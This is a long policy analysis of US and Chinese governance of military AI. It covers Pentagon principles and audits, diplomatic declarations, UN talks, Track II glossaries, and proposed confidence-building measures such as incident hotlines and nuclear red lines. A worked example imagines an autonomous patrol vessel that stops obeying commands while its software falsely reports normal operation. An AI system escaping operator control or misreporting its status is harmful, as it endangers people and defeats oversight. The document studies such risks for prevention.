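In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last three bear most on accidents. *Traceable* means that the relevant staff understand how a system was built and can audit it. *Reliable* means that it has defined uses and the military tests it for those uses throughout its life. *Governable* means that people can switch it off if it does something unintended. The directive applies all five principles to AI in weapons. A 2021 memo added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, including verification and real-time monitoring.

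The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a rare review of how the Pentagon applies the tenets in October 2026. It surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 at the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps toward applying the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten answers can't establish how common these problems are across more than 300 projects. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The office that teaches the rest of the department about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled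 only three of the posts.

The audit gives a rival better evidence than the principles do, because a careless government could publish the same principles but would be unlikely to invent a finding that four of its own project teams do not comply with them. That evidence is credible but not very reassuring. The audit is also hard to count as a confidence-building measure, because it became public through Congress's own auditor, not through a Pentagon effort to inform other countries.

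### What Washington disclosed and withdrew in 2026

The United States is most open about its ambitions in its 2026 strategy documents. Hegseth's public January strategy for military AI, which called for accepting more risk in exchange for speed, names the projects he wanted first, including Swarm Forge, for new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network, for AI agents in battle management. The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office lists the Maven Smart System (its main targeting software) and the War Data Platform among the programmes it supports, in a release that Soldier Systems (2026) reposted.

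Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech on 30 September. He said that a four-star officer would lead it and that it would build and supply autonomous systems for the whole military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Most of what outsiders know about the schedule comes from a one-page internal memo that reporters obtained. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. The reported text does not cover what the command's systems will do when they meet another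 country's forces in peacetime.

A memo on counter-drone weapons shows more clearly how review is changing. Hegseth signed it two days before his speech, and the Pentagon then announced it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once lawyers have the information they need, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay against the risk of use. A service may not repeat another's safety review unless something material has changed. Many of these weapons defend bases under human supervision, which exempts them from the senior review under 3000.09, so the faster checks may be most of the scrutiny they get.

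Trump's June memorandum also cancelled Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance attached to it, which included a public list of prohibited uses. One of these was removing people from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The rule against this also appears elsewhere, including in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the cancellation does not show that practice has changed. If there is a new list of prohibited uses, it may be in a classified annex that Trump ordered, where Chinese officials could not read it and be reassured.

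Chinese specialists read what Washington publishes. Less than three weeks after Trump signed the June memorandum, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), which describes the memorandum as an instruction to the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. This is a fair reading. Publishing a policy can correct a rival's mistaken beliefs, but here it confirmed something most Chinese planners would find worrying, and may have increased the pressure to race.

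### The Political Declaration

The United States has also tried to get other countries to adopt rules like its own. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it published a revised text that November. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to:

- review the legality of AI weapons and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses;
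- train the people who use AI not to trust it too readily;
- define what each system is for, test it for those uses and keep records that specialists can audit;
- build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

The declaration is not legally binding and includes no inspections. Governments agreed to publish information about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate to publish. The February version also asked for human control over nuclear decisions, but the State Department removed that passage from the November text. China and the United States later accepted a narrower commitment to human control in Lima.

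Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Most of the supporters are American allies and partners, so the declaration may help friendly militaries work to similar standards, but Washington does not yet learn anything from it about China's military, which worries it most. Because China has not endorsed the declaration, it has not promised to publish anything about its compliance. Its absence doesn't prove that its forces are careless, since a state can follow every item on the list without signing a text that a rival wrote.

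### China's position papers

China's fullest statement on military AI is the position paper it presented to the UN weapons talks in Geneva in December 2021. China urged states, especially major powers, to be prudent in developing military AI and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also called on them to keep weapons under human control and make sure people remain responsible for their use. It proposed sorting systems by risk and avoiding immature technology that could do serious damage.

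Many of these recommendations resemble American ones, but China's 2021 paper addresses them to all states and names no Chinese office, weapon or test. The Pentagon's directive names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists what they must verify. The People's Liberation Army may have strict internal rules, but any such rules are not public. The paper is therefore evidence of what Chinese diplomats want other countries to do, but only weak evidence of the rules Chinese officers must follow.

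China submitted papers to the same talks in 2018 and 2022 describing the weapons it would restrict. The 2018 paper gave five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it works without any human intervention, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. In 2022 China called weapons with such features unacceptable and proposed banning them. It treated other autonomous weapons as acceptable if people could suspend them at any time and their use complied with the laws of war. The two governments' promises about "autonomous weapons" therefore cover different machines. For example, China could accept a boat that picks its own targets but has an off switch, while the United States would require two rounds of senior approval for it.

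The arms control white paper of November 2025, China's first on the subject in twenty years, repeats the main themes of the 2021 paper and adds little about China's own forces. It covers subjects from nuclear weapons to outer space, with a short passage on military AI. Beijing has kept roughly the same position and language for four years, while the American position changed with the presidency.

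Defence Minister Dong Jun used similar language on 16 September 2026 at the Xiangshan Forum, China's annual defence conference in Beijing. Delegates came from nearly 100 countries and regions, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). Dong asked governments to "strengthen risk assessment, experience sharing and the establishment of rules and governance", according to The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*. He did not mention the United States directly, according to ABC Color's *El ministro chino de Defensa pide "prepararse antes de que llueva"* (2026). Four days later, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York, a meeting that would have suited the kind of experience sharing Dong called for. The reported passages of his speech contain no example of China sharing its own experience.

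A day earlier, Xie Siqiang (2026), of the Academy of Military Sciences, had been a little more specific about the dangers in the Chinese military's own newspaper. Xie wrote that AI was spreading quickly in command decisions and uncrewed combat, that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgment, and that an out-of-control autonomous system could escalate a conflict. American analysts list much the same risks, which is encouraging because each side can at least follow the other's reasoning. However, Xie was writing about militaries in general and did not discuss any Chinese failure.

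### Summits, UN votes and the Geneva decision

Both governments have also had chances to endorse multilateral texts. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and the UN General Assembly began voting on autonomous weapons.

| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023: general call for responsible use | Endorsed | Endorsed |
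| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024: more detailed "Blueprint for Action" | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026: 20 principles | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Geneva weapons conference, November 2026: two years to draft rules | Opposed binding rules, then accepted the decision | Accepted the decision |

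China endorsed the vaguest of the three summit texts but not the two more detailed ones. In Seoul it declined a document that included human control over nuclear decisions, two months before it accepted the narrower pledge in Lima, so opposition to every form of human control cannot explain its refusal in Seoul. The American position changed more. The United States backed the summit texts and voted for the 2023 resolution under Biden, then voted against the 2025 resolution and signed nothing in A Coruña under Trump.

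Thirty-five of the 85 countries present at A Coruña accepted a modest text with principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The text also encouraged them to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allows. The United States already does something close to this with Directive 3000.09, so it could probably have signed without publishing anything new. Its refusal may have more to do with the administration's view of international rules than with how it tests weapons.

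The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the United States and China, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explained that the report contained "elements for an instrument", meaning possible building blocks for a set of rules. Governments were to settle the legal form of any such rules at a conference in November.

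At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years and a non-binding text (Moise 2026, *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva*, relaying Reuters). Nearly 100 countries pressed for binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The agreement follows the chair's shorter timetable but still allows for the voluntary rules the United States wanted.

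China's part in the bargaining is less clear. It could have blocked the decision but did not. Chinese diplomats have long said that they could support a binding treaty when conditions are ripe, a position that carries little risk for Beijing as long as Washington and Moscow oppose one. The next two years may test that position, because negotiators will have to specify which weapons they mean. They could also require countries to report on their national weapons reviews, which would give outsiders their first official account of China's process, but nobody has agreed to that.

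### What an outsider can learn about each side

Neither government publishes how its uncrewed vessels behave when a foreign ship comes close or when they lose contact with their operators, which is what a captain would most want to know in the first minutes of an encounter. The American directive gives a general rule for armed systems that cannot complete an attack as planned, but it does not include any vessel's actual instructions, which an enemy could exploit.

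The published texts also contain no error rates. The Pentagon aims to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" and tells its research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds, but the directive gives no number. Neither side explains how far AI already helps to detect missile launches or prepare options for a nuclear response, uses that the Lima pledge does not rule out. There is no public count of American waivers or of approvals or refusals by Chinese reviewers.

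Most of what is known about China's military equipment comes from parades and procurement notices. The September 2025 parade in Beijing included uncrewed submarines, aircraft and ground robots. Their appearance shows that they exist, but not whether they work or how autonomously they operate. The Straits Times noted in its report on Dong's speech that it is unclear even which AI models the People's Liberation Army uses.

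| What an outsider might want to know | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Detailed directive from 2023, with an update ordered and its status unclear; 2026 targeting doctrine unreleased | General principles in papers from 2018 to 2025, addressed to all states |
| Review process | Approving officials, criteria, exemptions and waiver are public; results are not | No published process for AI weapons |
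| Testing standards | Kinds of test are public; pass marks are not | General calls for safety and reliability; no published military test standard for AI |
| Deployed systems | Some named, such as Maven and the Seahawk; no full list of autonomous weapons | Hardware seen at parades and in procurement notices; degree of autonomy mostly unknown |
| Accidents | No regular public reporting; some cases reach the press, such as the drone boats off California | No known official account of an accident involving military AI |

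## Measures proposed by American and Chinese experts

Experts outside government have gone into much more detail than the official texts. The fullest early list is in the 2021 CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, which sets out 13 measures with the benefits and drawbacks of each. They offered them for discussion and did not recommend any particular one. Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, had already called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, using the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972 as his example.

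The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) works on confidence-building measures for all states. It published the study by Puscas, and Horowitz and Scharre drew on an earlier UNIDIR paper about AI in military decisions. This work gives rivals a neutral vocabulary. But measures meant for every UN member can't specify which American and Chinese officers should call each other, so most proposals for these two countries come from American and Chinese specialists.

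### Rules for meetings between autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre's best-known proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet foreign forces. Governments would also share information before sending such systems into disputed areas, and their militaries would consult when questions arose. The rules would address the risk that one side misreads the other's manoeuvres. They would require governments to reveal little, since they cover only visible behaviour, though a predictable vessel is easier to provoke or obstruct.

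CNAS wants rules that each side would follow out of self-interest, as drivers keep to one side of the road. A government could start alone by declaring that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will always fire back. If every navy adopted this rule, none would gain by shooting first. But the rule depends on each ship identifying attacks correctly. A ship that mistook a warning flare for gunfire would fire back at an attack that had not happened, and so start the shooting.

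Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, proposes a stricter version for peacetime in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Both countries would require a person to approve any use of weapons during routine encounters, such as air intercepts or one ship shadowing another. An uncrewed vessel that lost its radio link would therefore be unable to fire. That would be a serious handicap in a war, but in peacetime losing an uncrewed boat is probably better than letting it shoot by mistake.

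Markings such as paint, lights, flags or a radio signal would show how autonomous a system is. They would convey this continuously, and an approaching captain could read them without help from headquarters. But a navy could use false markings, for example by marking a remotely steered boat as autonomous. CNAS adds that even operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing, and a foreign crew would know less. Many systems also switch between modes, so a fixed marking would sometimes be wrong.

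Closing some areas to autonomous systems would prevent some encounters altogether. The two sides would only need to exchange a map, and anyone could see a violation. In War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the analyst Erica Lonergan writes more generally that, under confidence-building measures, a departure from agreed behaviour can serve as an early warning.

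Choosing the areas is difficult because the riskiest waters are disputed, and staying out of them could look like giving up a claim. CNAS mentions exclusive economic zones, which reach 200 nautical miles from a coast, as possible areas to close. China has long objected to American military activity in its zone, while the United States insists on the right to operate there. Closing these zones to autonomous systems would therefore give China part of what it already wants.

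### Exchanges on testing and notice of exercises

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that governments ease the pressure to cut tests short by publishing how they test military AI, without revealing what a particular system can do. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of weapons, promoting the practice but keeping the reviews private. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest common test standards and joint civilian research on AI safety.

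Kahl proposes that the two countries exchange testing principles and documents, but not code, for AI used in surveillance, command and weapons. Qi Haotian is more cautious. In his essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he thinks limited sharing of testing practices might become possible. Such exchanges would be held on a schedule and would not need an incident to trigger them.

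A useful document might list the conditions a navy tests for, such as jamming, fog and crowded shipping lanes, and leave out the pass marks. It would show a rival that the navy had thought about these problems, but not that any vessel had passed or even that the tests had taken place.

Kahl proposes that each side announce peacetime exercises involving drone swarms or other autonomous systems, which outsiders could then observe, and share the safety lessons afterwards. Notice would reduce the chance that a rival mistook an exercise for an attack, but it would also reveal the timing and invite closer surveillance. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, goes further in his own reply to Sisson and suggests advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. Deployment notices would cover the encounters most likely to go wrong, but they would also reveal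 the systems' locations to a rival.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Kahl and Sun both belong to the main unofficial forum on this subject, a Track II dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since October 2019. Members of a Track II dialogue are experts who do not speak for their governments but often brief them. This one had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues.

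The idea for the talks came out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, participants recalled in a Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, said the founders worried that two countries arming quickly without talking could drift into a conflict neither wanted. They hoped that norms agreed between the two would later spread to other countries, as he thought had happened with nuclear weapons. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, funds the work.

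Kahl leads the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists on the Chinese team two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University, along with specialists in law, engineering and international relations. Some other members preferred not to be named. Retired officers can explain military thinking without committing the army to anything. This makes the talks easier to hold but limits what they can achieve.

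The group published nothing for its first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail, which Meserole considered among the most useful things the group did. He reasoned that if Americans believe Chinese experts don't understand the dangers, they will expect China to rush and use that to argue for rushing themselves. The memos gave each team evidence that the other understood the dangers, but did not show whether the officials who set test schedules had read them or agreed.

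The group also discussed imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, wrote scenarios in which nobody could tell which country had caused an accident. At some meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices revealed what each feared most.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, said in the webinar that the experts had built mutual understanding but that political tension had limited their progress. New sanctions made meetings harder to arrange. Schneider also described an imbalance in what the two teams could discuss, because the United States had published policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

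### Two glossaries

The dialogue's most tangible product is a pair of glossaries. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and they agreed on a joint interpretation of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS. Each team published its own definitions in August 2024, with additions in 2025 and 2026. Xiao said that a glossary of nuclear terms, which the five established nuclear powers took ten years to produce, had encouraged them to try.

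The entries on "meaningful human control" show why the exercise matters. The American definition in Brookings (2024) has three parts:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to act lawfully.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and its operators have the right training.

In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese team notes that the phrase is not an official military term. It interprets the phrase to mean that a person must confirm the machine's judgment at critical points, including just before a strike. An uncrewed boat that hunts a certain type of ship could meet the American definition if a well-informed commander launched it, but it would meet the Chinese one only if somebody approved each attack. The Chinese team's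 definition is also stricter than Beijing's 2022 position, which accepts some autonomous weapons that people can suspend.

"Loss of control" has a similar problem. The American team uses it to mean that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese team also applies it to a system that fails to follow the objectives people intended, though it says in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) that Chinese literature has no established definition. A patrol boat that strays off course but still obeys a recall order would therefore be out of control only in the Chinese sense. If the two governments agreed to report every "loss of control", Washington could in good faith leave such an incident unreported, and Beijing could conclude that Washington had broken the agreement.

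Neither glossary binds an official. They are still useful to negotiators, who can find such gaps before a crisis does it for them.

### Preventing crises and preparing for them

Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides measures into governance, which makes a crisis involving military AI less likely, and preparedness, which limits the harm if one happens. A testing exchange belongs under governance, while a hotline is mostly preparedness because it is used only after something has gone wrong.

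Sisson divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. In the collision imagined earlier, the software fault was the initiation, the ramming was the action, the sailors' injuries were the effect, and sending a destroyer to the scene was the response. If the destroyer also relies on AI, the response can start another crisis. She separates technical failures from government decisions, including unauthorised uses, because better testing would help with technical failures but do little about the other causes.

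Governments can't work on everything at once, so Sun compares three ways to set priorities. They could multiply the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. They could count the scenarios in which a given kind of system might cause trouble, though some scenarios will be missing. Or they could begin with the technology closest to deployment. Sun prefers this third approach, while also watching for immature technologies that might suddenly enter service.

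Sun also wants militaries to log cases where a system's decision differs sharply from what its operators expected, such as when a drone picks the wrong target. Kahl similarly proposes a shared list of failure types, which would let an officer report a known kind of fault without explaining the software behind it. Sun warns about counting people as a safeguard, because in many systems nominally under human control, the person gives only formal approval and has little chance to intervene.

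Xiao's reply is more political. She argues that mistrust is the main obstacle and asks both countries to define the sensitive areas where they will not cooperate, then stop expanding them. She is partly objecting to American export controls and investment limits. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests that governments avoid new sanctions just before official talks. This would not reveal any military secrets, but Washington would probably see it as a concession made to get a meeting.

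### Nuclear red lines and cyberattacks

In September 2026 the dialogue published two papers under the Brookings title *Advancing human control of military AI*, one by Sisson and one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both start from the danger that an AI system might break into a government's nuclear command network and leave that government minutes to decide whether it was under attack.

According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argues that only people should have authority to start an AI-assisted cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of meaningful human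 control, so that the two countries don't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Kahl had earlier suggested that both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command at all.

These promises differ in what they allow. Suppose an American cyber unit places an AI agent in a network that carries Chinese nuclear communications. Sisson's rule would permit this if a person had ordered it, and Jiang's apparently would too. Kahl's would forbid it but would still allow human hackers to break in without AI. All three rules are hard to check, because the victim can see the intrusion but not whether a person ordered it. A rule requiring human authority could still prevent some accidental attacks if each government enforced it on its own forces, whether or not the other side believed it was doing so.

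Secrecy makes the promise on nuclear networks harder to keep than the one on civilian infrastructure. Sun points out that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions. A cyber unit told to stay out of nuclear networks needs to know which networks those are, but a list of them would be very useful to an enemy. Hospitals and power stations are easier to protect because their existence is not secret. Xiao likewise proposes that the governments agree on categories of protected infrastructure and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities.

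Sun proposes building on the Lima statement by persuading Britain, France and Russia to accept the same principle. Britain and France already have, so only Russia remains. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so he also wants experts to divide nuclear operations into steps and identify the risk AI brings to each. That would address the problem of false alarms, which the Lima statement does not, but each side would have to describe something about how its warning system works.

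Horowitz and Scharre proposed a narrower measure, a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed bombers or submarines that are meant to return. When they wrote, they knew of no country that had deployed one armed this way. They also acknowledged a drawback to keeping people in charge of every launch, since a state afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike might want an automatic way to retaliate.

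The main designs, including those for communication in a crisis, compare as follows.

| Proposal | Proposed by | What passes, and when | Failure it addresses | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement | CNAS; Zhou Bo on the same model | Rules in advance; consultation after an encounter | Misread manoeuvres | Predictable behaviour a rival can exploit |
| Markings | CNAS | Degree of autonomy, shown at all times | Doubt about who is in control | Reveals how a system is operating |
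| Closed areas | CNAS | A map; a complaint after any entry | Unplanned encounters | Very little; the cost is to territorial claims |
| Testing exchange | CNAS, Kahl, Qi | Procedures, at scheduled meetings | Fear that the rival skips tests | May help the rival build better weapons |
| Exercise or deployment notice | Kahl, Sun | Time and type beforehand, lessons afterwards | Routine activity mistaken for attack | Timing and, for deployments, location |
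| Nuclear and cyber red lines | Sisson, Jiang, Kahl, Xiao | A declaration; no regular reports | Attacks no person ordered | May expose which networks matter |
| Military AI hotline or contact points | Jiang, Qi, Xiao | Facts about an accident, once it is discovered | Silence and guesswork | Reveals faults and sometimes operations |
| Pause over suspected fakes | Dong Ting of CISS | Consultation within hours of a suspicious video or recording | Reaction to forged evidence | May reveal how a state detects fakes |

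### An incident notice worked through

Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents because one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack. Xiao thinks starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies is more practical. Qi outlines a message and Kahl asks for standard procedures, but nobody in this group has published a complete form. The following design combines their ideas, with invented times and distances.

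Suppose that at 02:00 an unarmed American patrol vessel in the South China Sea stops obeying commands and turns towards a Chinese-held reef 60 kilometres away. At 20 kilometres an hour, it will arrive at 05:00. Its operators notice at 02:10.

The agreement requires a notice when a military system using AI meets two conditions: it does something its operators did not order or they cannot stop it, and it could reach the other side's forces, territory or networks within a day. The first condition covers both teams' definitions of losing control. The second excludes the many faults that do not concern the other side, such as a drone crash on a test range in Nevada. The operators do not need to know the cause before they report.

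The duty officer at U.S. Indo-Pacific Command would send the notice to the duty officer at China's Southern Theater Command, with standing permission to do so without asking Washington. Copies would go to both defence ministries and to diplomats. In Beijing, the natural diplomatic recipient is the foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles AI. Washington divides the subject among several agencies, according to The Straits Times, and would have to choose one.

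The first notice is due within 30 minutes of discovery, here by 02:40, which gives the Chinese side two hours and twenty minutes before the vessel arrives. Updates follow every two hours, and a written account is due within three days.

Qi's template includes the time window, the affected sector, the sender's confidence about who or what was responsible, any signs of spoofing (false signals that deceive a system), and steps to contain the problem. For a vessel, its position and a request to the other side are also useful.

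| Field | Entry in this case | What the Chinese side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Fault began between 01:30 and 02:00 | Its own radar record of the turn |
| System | One unarmed surface vessel, with position and course | Position and course, but not what is inside the hull |
| Cause | Software fault suspected, low confidence | Nothing directly |
| Spoofing | Satellite position is 4 kilometres off the vessel's own estimate | Whether nearby ships have the same error |
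| Containment | Four similar vessels told to stop at 02:25 | Whether those within radar range have stopped |
| Request | Stay 2 kilometres away; a recovery ship is coming | Whether the ship follows the stated route |

The recipient must also be able to tell that the notice is real. Kahl proposes agreed methods for verifying text and voice, because AI can now imitate an officer convincingly. The Chinese duty officer could call back on a known line and ask for a code the two commands had exchanged in advance. This would confirm who sent the message, but not that its contents are true.

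The system could fail first on the American side. The vessel's software might report that everything was normal, so that nobody noticed the fault until a Chinese ship's crew did. Or the duty officer might notice it but hesitate to report it, since a false alarm would embarrass the navy and a correct one would reveal a weakness to a rival. A deadline that starts at discovery also lets a dishonest sender claim to have discovered the fault later than it did.

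The Chinese side could fail too. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by The Straits Times, argues that Chinese officials will not communicate with Americans in a crisis until top leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days. Here they have less than three hours, so the agreement should not depend on a reply. It could require only that the duty officer pass the notice to ships near the reef, which would already have written orders to keep their distance and hold fire unless attacked. Beijing might accept this more readily than giving a junior officer authority to negotiate.

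A subtler danger is that once the system exists, officials may treat a missing notice as evidence of an attack. Suppose Chinese officials think that a government with a real accident would send a notice on time in nine cases out of ten, while one planning an attack would send a false notice in three out of ten. If they start at even odds, they would judge an accident three times as likely as an attack when a notice arrives on time, and an attack seven times as likely as an accident when it doesn't. The probabilities are made up, but any system that honest governments usually obey will have this effect, and a slow bureaucracy could make an accident look like an attack. A notice sent by the deadline should therefore count as on time even if most of its fields are marked "unknown". Jiang's hotline would allow for this, because a government could use it to report that an event was still under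 investigation.

The same form works less well for a cyber accident. If an American defensive agent followed an intruder into a Chinese port's computers and shut some down, an exact notice would reveal that American software was inside and help China find any other tools there. Qi's template requires only the affected sector. Naming only "ports" would reveal less, but Chinese engineers would have a whole industry to search. They could check whether the activity stopped at the promised time, though an attacker in full control of the agent could also stop it on time.

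### What the governments have taken up

Human control over nuclear weapons is the clearest match between an expert proposal and an official commitment. Horowitz and Scharre proposed it in 2021. Kahl said in the Brookings webinar that participants in the dialogue had agreed on it before Biden and Xi endorsed it in Lima. The dialogue's funder, Andrew Forrest, credited the glossary, and the timing is consistent with that, since the glossary came out less than three months before Lima.

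It is hard to show that the dialogue led to the pledge. Washington had asked China for it before the glossary appeared, and other experts had also pressed for it, including Scharre and Michael Depp, who call it a step they had argued for in War on the Rocks. The dialogue may still have helped persuade Beijing to agree. CISS does research for China's foreign ministry, according to Xiao and colleagues, so its experts had a way to pass on what they heard. Qi writes in the same collection that Track II talks have had tangible effects on policy, but he does not trace a particular decision to them.

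The evidence that experts influenced the incident channel is weaker. Xiao published her call for contact points on 3 September 2026, Jiang's hotline paper appeared the same month, and Bessent proposed an official alert system on 20 September. But hotlines were not a new idea, and Bessent may have got his from his own staff or from Cold War practice. The official channel also lacks the named military contacts that Jiang wanted. The Straits Times reported shortly before the Washington summit that neither government had publicly endorsed the dialogue's proposals.

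Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models is closer to Xiao's suggestion of a joint technical group on frontier AI than to Kahl's proposed exchange on weapons. The two governments have not announced an autonomous incidents agreement, a marking scheme, closed areas, notice of AI exercises or a rule on human authority over cyberattacks. So far they have preferred measures that disclose little about their forces. Similarly, Sun's essay in the June collection advises them to deepen the principles they already share first, and not to rush into technical cooperation between their militaries.

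## Political and practical obstacles

Most of the proposals that Washington and Beijing have not adopted would require them to reveal something about their forces or to accept a claim they can't check, and claims about software are unusually hard to check.

### Why inspectors can't see autonomy

When Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear forces, satellites and inspectors could count silos, submarines and bombers. Counting weapons would not show how autonomous they are. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, points out that a machine's appearance does not show how much it operates on its own and how much a person controls it remotely. One weapon may also work in several ways that look the same to someone watching a test launch. Kania quotes a Chinese missile designer who expected commanders to be able to steer future cruise missiles in real time, launch them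 with no further guidance, or give them new tasks in flight.

Radio traffic is only a weak clue to whether an uncrewed boat is operating autonomously. A silent boat may be waiting for orders, and one that transmits constantly may only be sending back images. A rival could jam the link to see whether the boat carries on, but the boat's owner might mistake the jamming for the start of an attack.

Software updates make verification even harder. Suppose Chinese inspectors board an American patrol boat in March and confirm that it cannot fire without an operator's approval. In April a technician installs a new version of the software that drops the approval step. The boat looks the same, but the March finding no longer holds. A device on board could compare the software's digital fingerprint (a short code that changes whenever the software does) with the one recorded in March, without revealing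 the software itself. But both navies would have to trust the device, and the owner could hide a second computer elsewhere in the hull.

Even the March inspection might not have settled much. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on a huge set of learned numbers that nobody can read like a list of instructions, so the inspectors would have to test the boat in many situations. Few navies would agree to such tests, because the inspectors would learn how the boat recognises a target, and therefore how to fool it.

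In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) urges American officials to doubt that guardrails they can't verify or enforce will do much to constrain China. This is a good objection to promises about what a weapon's software will do, but it has much less force against measures that involve no such promise. Radar can show whether a boat kept its distance, and an observer can see whether an exercise took place on the announced day. A phone call about a runaway vessel is useful if the recipient can confirm even part of the report, such as the vessel's course.

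The Lima statement on human control of nuclear decisions and any pledge to keep a person in charge of cyberattacks address some of the worst dangers. But neither side can check whether the other is keeping such promises, because they concern how its systems work internally.

### A lead to protect and weaknesses to hide

On 26 September 2026, just after the White House announced the incident channel, Donald Trump told reporters that he did not want to combine American and Chinese work on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report.

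He was mainly answering lawmakers and technology executives who wanted AI development to slow down, and he had approved the incident channel that same week, so he was hardly ruling out hotlines. But his principle that the leader should not share would count against any exchange of testing methods, including the one Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, described in November. Bessent takes a narrower view of what competition rules out. He told CNBC after the Shenzhen summit that keeping a human involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He is right about that promise, because neither side has to reveal how well its software works in order to make it.

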